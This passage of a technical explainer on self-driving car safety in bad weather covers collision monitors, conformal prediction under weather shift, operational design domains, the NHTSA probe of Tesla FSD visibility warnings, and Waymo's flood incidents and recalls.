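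The same paper describes a method by Kaczmarek that treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor, with measured rates of misses and false alarms and a distribution of delays. An engineer can use these measurements to calculate a limit on the risk of failure over a fixed period. For example, if a monitor misses 5% of failures and reports 20% of the others too late, the car gets no useful warning for 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 24% of failures. The calculation assumes that the measured rates apply to the present conditions, but a monitor tested in light rain may miss far more failures in a storm.

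### Detection rates and false alarms

A monitor that raises an alarm all the time will detect every failure, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. *Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of collision monitor with the same limit on false alarms, using a simulated car half a metre long that drove at about 3 m/s through crossing traffic. Its controller solves an optimisation problem every 0.05 seconds to find a path that keeps clear of the other cars.

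The first monitor combined 15 conventional detectors, which used quantities such as predicted clearance and time to collision. The second used the multipliers that the optimisation produces as a by-product, one for each safety constraint. A multiplier measures how much easier the driving task would become if its constraint were slightly looser. In a simple braking problem, it equals the difference between the acceleration the task requires and the highest safe acceleration. It is zero for a parked car and large for one approaching the same obstacle quickly. Chahine and colleagues add up the multipliers and raise an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

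The thresholds were set on 500 training scenarios so that each detector raised false alarms in at most 10% of the harmless ones. The 2,000 new scenarios included 309 collisions that braking at the start could have prevented. An alarm counted only if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment when braking could prevent the collision.

| Monitor | Collisions flagged in time |
|---|---|
| 15 conventional detectors | 47% |
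| Multipliers | 69% |
| Both together | 75% |

Combining the conventional detectors with the multipliers may raise more false alarms than using either alone, so the last row is not a fair comparison. In all 78 of the remaining collisions, a quarter of the total, the failure showed in what the car observed and at least one monitor raised an alarm, but typically 0.05 seconds too late.

Chahine and colleagues also tested the fallback by replaying the 85 collisions that only the multipliers had flagged in time and braking fully from the moment of the alarm. This prevented 82 of them. These replays used the normal friction coefficient of 0.8. When the researchers reduced friction by a quarter, the number of collisions that braking could have prevented at the start rose from 309 to 402. Delaying every measurement by 0.1 seconds raised it to 969. A small delay did far more harm than a moderate loss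 of grip in this test, although this might differ at highway speeds.

A false-alarm rate of 10% would be intolerable on the road. If one encounter in 1,000 would end in a collision and the monitor detects 69% of those, only about one alarm in 146 is real. A car that braked hard for each alarm would endanger the traffic behind it, and a driver who was merely warned would soon ignore the warnings.

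How many false alarms to accept depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Taylor and colleagues give a rule for deciding which camera detections to keep, and the same reasoning applies to alarms. If one miss is as bad as λ false alarms, the system should react whenever the probability of danger is at least 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%. The rule needs accurate probabilities, and bad weather can make those inaccurate too.

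### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Kwon and colleagues' shield uses to set its margin, can also set a monitor's threshold. Suppose a car estimates its distance to obstacles and an engineer has recorded *n* past errors in those estimates. The engineer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as a bound. The next error will exceed this bound with probability at most δ.

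With 99 past errors and a δ of 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest of those errors. If the new error arises in the same way as the old ones, it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks in the combined list. It exceeds the bound only if it is among the five largest, which has a probability of 5%. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the distance estimates are poor, though poor estimates produce a large bound.

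A car can use the bound as a monitor as well as a safety margin, because errors that keep exceeding it are evidence that conditions have changed. A single error above the bound is not enough, since with a δ of 5% and ten predictions a second, the car would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. The car also has to find out the true value soon after each prediction. It can do this when it predicts its own position half a second ahead, but not when it fails to detect a pedestrian.

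The argument about ranks assumes that the past and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the combined list is equally likely. Rain breaks this assumption. Suppose the errors on dry days are spread evenly between 0 and 4 metres, so the 5% bound is about 3.8 metres. If the errors double in rain, ranging from 0 to 8 metres, they exceed the bound 52.5% of the time, so the guarantee fails in the conditions where the car most needs it. Taylor and colleagues add that weather lasts for minutes and may be rare in the recorded data, so the images a car takes during a shower are not random draws from that data.

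### Versions for bounded shift

Some versions allow past and future data to differ by a limited amount. A common measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions. If the distance between the distributions of old and new errors is at most ρ, the failure rate is at most δ + ρ. A designer who wants a failure rate of at most 5% and is confident that the distance is at most 3% can therefore calculate the bound with a δ of 2%. In the rain example the distance is 50%, so no δ can guarantee a 5% failure rate, and the designer would have to use the largest possible error as the bound.

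Knowing ρ is difficult. Measuring it requires data from the new conditions, and a designer with enough of that data could recalculate the bound instead. Another version gives less weight to past examples that seem unlike the present. Taylor and colleagues report that it improved results under simulated sudden changes, but its guarantee still contains the unknown distance, so the weights are educated guesses. A third approach widens the bound after each failure and narrows it after successes. It needs no limit on the shift, but it controls only the long-run failure rate, and the failures may all come in the first seconds of a storm.

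Designers can also calibrate separately for each kind of weather. Taylor and colleagues tried this with YOLOv8x, a widely used object detector, and allowed it to miss an average of 20% of the objects in an image. The detector scores each possible object and counts only those that pass a threshold. With a single threshold for all weather, it missed 25.1% of objects in fog. With separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image.

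Darkness was harder to handle. On another set of images, a detector using a threshold chosen for clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds brought this back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false detections per image, too many for a car to brake for. The stopping proof also requires the car to detect every obstacle, so a 20% miss rate is still far too high.

The method's guarantee for each kind of weather also depends on recognising when the weather has changed. The programs that Taylor and colleagues used to recognise the weather from camera images could not reliably identify fog, the condition in which the single threshold had failed.

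### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

The same question is central to a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone to steer, accelerate and brake while the driver supervises. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view was impaired. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, wants to know whether this software detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time.

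NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, including one in which the car struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) estimates the number of vehicles at 3,203,754 and lists nine crashes, including the fatal one, with six more incidents under review.

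In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the software had failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or had given no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These concerns are based on incident data, and NHTSA has not found a defect in the vehicles. The case is also not mainly about rain. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain.

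Tesla's answers to NHTSA are only partly public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asks the agency to keep the marked parts of the company's first response secret permanently, on the grounds that competitors could benefit from them. Tesla also asked to keep all of a later response confidential, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) confirms that no public version exists.

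According to NHTSA's documents, Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. In April 2025 Tesla said publicly that a technique called direct photon counting had eliminated the cameras' problem with glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

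In its July letter, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. These delays determine whether a warning is useful. If recognition took one second and the driver needed two more to respond, a car at 25 m/s would travel 75 metres before the driver braked and another 39.8 metres before it stopped on a dry road. The agency also asks for counts of missed and false detections, and why a 2024 update changed one alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

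A driver who doesn't expect a warning may respond slowly to one. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they had to intervene. The agency asks Tesla whether a series of public statements match the system's abilities. One of them is a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

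Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including those about the crashes, the driver alerts and false detections. The investigation appears to be still open in early December 2026, with no public finding of a defect and no recall. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that NHTSA has to carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the agency typically finishes one within 18 months, which here would mean by September 2027.

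## Limiting operation to the conditions covered by the guarantee

A runtime monitor can detect a wet road only when the car is on it or close to it. An operator can act sooner by keeping the car away from roads where the proof's assumptions are likely to fail. The operational design domain is the stated conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's utilities regulator, cites the state's legal definition, which covers geographic area, type of road, speed range, weather and time of day.

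### A rule about rain and a premise about grip

Suppose the example car starts to brake when the gap to the lorry shrinks to 58.0 metres, the distance it needs to stop from 25 m/s when μ is 0.7. The proof that it stops in time assumes that μ is at least 0.7, but includes no assumption about rain. A dispatcher can follow a rule such as "no driving in heavy rain" by checking the weather, but the rule supports the proof only if there is evidence that μ is at least 0.7 wherever and whenever the rule lets the car drive.

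Some dry roads don't meet the guarantee's assumption about friction either. The car hits the lorry at 6.0 m/s when the friction coefficient is 0.66, the lowest value Müller and Müller measured on dry asphalt.

Roads also stay wet after rain. Soon after a storm ends, the rain gauge reads zero and driving is allowed again under the rule, but water can remain in wheel ruts, in shade or around a blocked drain. Even in sunshine, the car hits the lorry at 13.4 m/s on a patch with a μ of 0.5. A bridge may be wet under a clear sky from dew or an overnight shower, and it can freeze before the road on either side because cold air reaches it from below as well as above. The rule can also be too strict, since a rough, well-drained surface may keep a μ above 0.7 in heavy rain.

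The weather report may also be for the wrong place. Waymo (2022) noted that weather stations are typically at airports, and that conditions can differ even between San Francisco's airport and the city's Sunset district. One station in the region is on a mountain at 3,553 feet, above most of the clouds it might be expected to report.

An operator could add a waiting period after rain, but would still have to show that it is long enough. To claim with 95% confidence that μ falls below 0.7 on at most one permitted trip in 1,000, the operator would need to measure grip on about 3,000 independent trips and never find μ below 0.7. Ordinary trips provide little of this evidence because cars can measure grip well only when they brake or corner hard.

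ISO 34503 (2023), an international standard for describing operational design domains, lists rainfall and the state of the road surface as separate attributes. A designer who follows it can exclude wet roads as well as rain, but enforcing that exclusion requires finding out which roads are wet.

### Limits that come from a proof

Designers usually write the domain first and look for a proof afterwards. In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) also use proof attempts to find the conditions that belong in the domain. Their example is a car that drives itself within its lane at up to 100 km/h. They point out that a domain such as "in Gothenburg during daytime" is hard to complete, because many factors matter and engineers have no standard procedure for finding them. A proof attempt helps because it fails until the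 engineer has supplied every condition the proof needs.

Their safety controller resembles the one in the faulty proof described earlier, but its check is correct. It passes on the driving software's request to accelerate only if the gap is at least

*v*T + *a*T²/2 + (*v* + *a*T)²/(2*b*)

where T is the longest time between decisions, *a* the greatest acceleration the software may request and *b* the deceleration under full braking. This is the distance the car would cover if it accelerated as hard as possible until the next decision and then braked fully. If the gap is smaller, the controller brakes at once. The proof in KeYmaera X relies on these conditions:

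- The sensing software reports every obstacle while the gap is still at least *v*²/(2*b*).
- The driving software never requests more acceleration than *a*.
- The brakes deliver *b* whenever the controller asks for it.
- The car never rolls backwards.

An engineer can translate most of these conditions into limits on where the car may drive. The sensing condition sets a minimum visibility for each speed. Selvaraj and colleagues note that the ban on rolling backwards excludes steep roads with little friction. A stationary car with its wheels locked slides down any slope whose gradient exceeds the friction coefficient μ, so on black ice with a μ of 0.15 the gradient limit is 15%.

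The braking condition depends on slope as well as grip. On a 10% downhill gradient with a μ of 0.7, gravity reduces the maximum deceleration to about 0.6*g*, and the example car needs 65.9 metres to stop instead of 58.0. Even if it braked as soon as it saw the lorry at 60 metres, it could stop in time only on downhill gradients of up to about 3%. A domain that specified grip and visibility but not slope would be unsafe, and an engineer would discover the omission when trying to prove that the brakes always deliver *b*.

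The method finds only conditions that the model can represent, so it could not produce a limit on floodwater here. Selvaraj and colleagues also acknowledge that the model assumes the car follows each acceleration request accurately, whereas real cars have delays and disturbances.

### Perception contracts

A visibility limit is hard to set for a camera because the camera's errors depend on the light, the weather and the software that interprets the image. A perception contract sets bounds on those errors for each situation. It splits the safety argument into a proof that the controller is safe whenever the errors stay within these bounds, and tests of whether they do.

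Suppose the example car starts to brake when its camera reports a gap of 60 metres. With a μ of 0.7 it needs 58.0 metres to stop, so the camera can overestimate the gap by up to 2.0 metres. The engineer tests the camera software on many images from each combination of light and weather. If the error stays below 1 metre in drizzle but reaches 3 metres when the sun is low, the engineer can include drizzle in the domain but must exclude low sun. At 24 m/s the car needs only 53.9 metres, which leaves room for an error of 6.1 metres, so the engineer could instead permit driving in low sun at that lower speed.

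*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), from Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois, automates this process for an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through a series of gates. The program uses the test images and the safety requirement to adjust the error bounds, then returns conditions under which the vehicle is safe. It also found conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

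Testing is a better basis for a weather limit than a designer's guess, but it can only sample the possible images. If the sampled rain images show no drops on the lens, the resulting domain may include rain that the camera can't handle.

### What the rules require

SAE J3016, the standard that supplies most of the industry's vocabulary, defines the operational design domain but sets no weather limits. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It requires strategies for weather that shortens the car's detection range, such as slowing down, returning control to the driver or not switching on. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself. At 25 m/s it travels 250 metres in that time, so it must predict the end of its domain from much further away than it can detect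 a lorry.

California leaves most of the choice of operating limits to the company. In November 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a domain for Waymo that covers all speed limits, all hours and, according to Waymo's filing, "all rain, fog, and other conditions". The domain excludes driverless operation only when snow or ice has accumulated widely on the road. Waymo may restrict its cars further by time, place or weather. A car that encounters conditions outside its current limits must be capable of reaching a minimal risk condition, which usually means pulling over and stopping.

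California adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations on 28 April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2026). They allow the DMV to set its own limits on an operator's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions when public safety requires it (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The DMV can therefore respond to a weather problem without withdrawing the whole permit.

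For most vehicles, California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* also requires a company that applies to deploy to certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain". If heavy rain falls on 1% of 50,000 miles, the company has 500 test miles in heavy rain. Those may reveal a camera that fails in every storm, but they are far too few to measure how often a rare failure occurs.

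### Waymo's flooded roads

In early April 2026, an empty Waymo car became stranded in floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, as Off the Kuff's *Waymo to resume service in San Antonio after two flooding incidents* recounts. On 20 April, another empty Waymo car came to floodwater too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio (2026), but nobody was hurt.

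The car's sensors had detected the water. From 40 mph on a wet road with a μ of 0.5, a car with a half-second delay can stop in 41.5 metres. The recall report does not give the distance at which the car detected the water, so it is unclear whether the car had that much room. But the report describes a defect in the software's response, which on faster roads might slow the car for such water without stopping it.

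Waymo restricted its service the same day, and its safety board decided on 24 April to recall all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and revised maps to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, records that the final remedy was still under development and requires Waymo to describe it in an amended report. No such description appears to be public as of early December 2026.

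The interim limits failed to prevent another case within a month. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). An empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and got stuck. Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to plan its operations, but Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the car reached the water before any flash-flood alert. Waymo's other triggers had not taken effect either, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. A few other cars were delayed. *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (Hurt, 2026) reports that a passenger whose car got through without a tow told the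 newspaper she was surprised that it had not sensed the water ahead.

Pausing service in response to a weather alert can work if the alert comes before the flooding. On Christmas Day 2025, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because of a flash-flood warning early that morning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. In Atlanta, the same kind of rule took effect too late. A limit that depends on a warning is fully in place only after the warning is issued, the operator decides to act and the cars get off the road.

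Waymo had more notice on 18 November 2026, when heavy rain flooded streets in the San Francisco Bay Area. It had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before suspending service at about 11 a.m., according to an incident registry entry, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026). By then one car was blocking traffic at a flooded intersection and another was disabled elsewhere in the city. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through the flooded streets. Reducing the fleet put fewer cars at risk but did not protect those still on the road when their streets flooded.

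These accounts do not establish whether each car entered deep water or stopped in front of it, so they cannot show whether the fault found in April recurred. The two failures would need different repairs, because a car that drives into a flood has to stop sooner, while one that stops safely but blocks an intersection needs a way to turn around.

Five days later, Waymo paused service before the bad weather arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the Bay Area pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November because of forecasts of a severe storm and exceptionally high tides. The city was asking people to avoid nonessential travel. Pausing early avoided the delays of a late warning, but it also removed cars from streets that might have stayed passable.

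Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May after its cars had trouble with construction zones there. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it began to return on 25 June with software that recognises these zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. A comparable software remedy for flooding would have to improve both the detection of water and the decision to stop. Even a completed remedy may not satisfy regulators. In November, California temporarily barred Waymo from freeways after a series of incidents, including one involving three cars in an active construction zone.

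### Comparing crashes in rain and in clear weather

If automated cars crash less often than human drivers in rain, keeping them off the road when it rains reduces safety. Abdel-Aty and Ding attempted an early comparison in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024). They matched crashes that happened in similar circumstances, using 2,100 crashes of cars with automated driving or driver-assistance systems and about 35,000 crashes of human-driven cars. They concluded that cars with automated driving systems were less likely to crash in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning. The data predate most of today's driverless taxi service.

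Crash records do not directly measure how far each kind of car drove in each kind of weather. To see why this matters for comparisons, suppose people and automated cars drive equally well, with 4 crashes per million miles in dry weather and 8 in rain. People drive 10% of their miles in rain. Automated cars drive half as many miles in rain as people do, and the same number in dry weather.

| Per million miles of human driving | People | Automated cars |
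|---|---|---|
| Miles in dry weather | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Miles in rain | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Crashes in dry weather | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Crashes in rain | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Crashes per million miles driven | 4.4 | 4.2 |

The automated cars drive no better than people, but they avoided some of the more dangerous miles. In the crash records, they have 0.11 rain crashes for every dry one, compared with 0.22 for people, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that automation halves the relative risk of rain. The overall crash rate also falls by about 4%, but only because the cars avoided those miles.

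Dividing crashes by miles within each kind of weather corrects this error if the categories are narrow enough. But operators withdraw their cars in the worst rain. If 90% of rainy miles are in light rain, with 7 crashes per million miles, and 10% are in storms, with 17, human drivers average 8 crashes per million rainy miles. Equally skilled automated cars that drive only in the light rain would average 7 and appear 12.5% safer. A fair comparison has to match the intensity of the rain, the roads and the time of day, and count the miles driven in each combination.

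In a more recent comparison by Waymo, cited in its January 2026 filing, the company's driverless cars were involved in fewer crashes that caused injuries or set off airbags than human benchmarks on surface streets. The filing's summary gives no separate figures for rain, so it doesn't show whether the cars keep this advantage on wet roads. Avoiding storms may not be enough to explain the overall advantage, since heavy rain makes up a small share of driving in most of the cities Waymo serves.

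### Lost service and the risk of stopping

Every restriction on when or where a robotaxi service operates cancels trips. Waymo was providing more than 450,000 rides a week in January 2026, or about 64,000 a day. The Atlanta flood halted its service there for about a week, and San Antonio went without it for much longer. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Transport Topics that a pause was responsible in the short term, but that in the long term "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather".

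The effect of withdrawing automated cars on safety depends on what passengers do instead. Suppose automated cars have 4 crashes per million miles in light rain and people have 7. If the operator withdraws its cars and people drive the same million miles, there are three more crashes, although the operator's own record improves. In a flood, fewer people will drive instead if the city has asked them to stay at home, and an automated car that can't recognise deep water may be more dangerous than a human driver. The safety case is therefore stronger for restricting automated cars on low-lying roads during a storm than for banning them in any rain.

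A taxi that stops in its lane also endangers the traffic behind it. A human driver at 25 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 101 metres to stop on a road with a μ of 0.5, and may not be able to see that far in heavy rain.

The problem grows when many cars reach the limits of their domain at the same time. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. The stopped cars could still have made it worse, because a stopped car does most harm when traffic is already congested. A storm can also affect a whole fleet at once, so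 a fallback that is acceptable for one car may block a city when hundreds use it.

Withdrawing cars before a storm keeps them from being stranded but, like a sensitive monitor, produces false alarms. If a flood with the fleet on the road would do 20 times as much harm as a day without service, the operator should withdraw the fleet even when the chance of flooding is just above 5%, although about 19 out of 20 such withdrawals would be unnecessary. Cars that could reliably stop for deep water and turn around would reduce the harm from a flood, so the operator could keep them running when the chance of flooding is higher.
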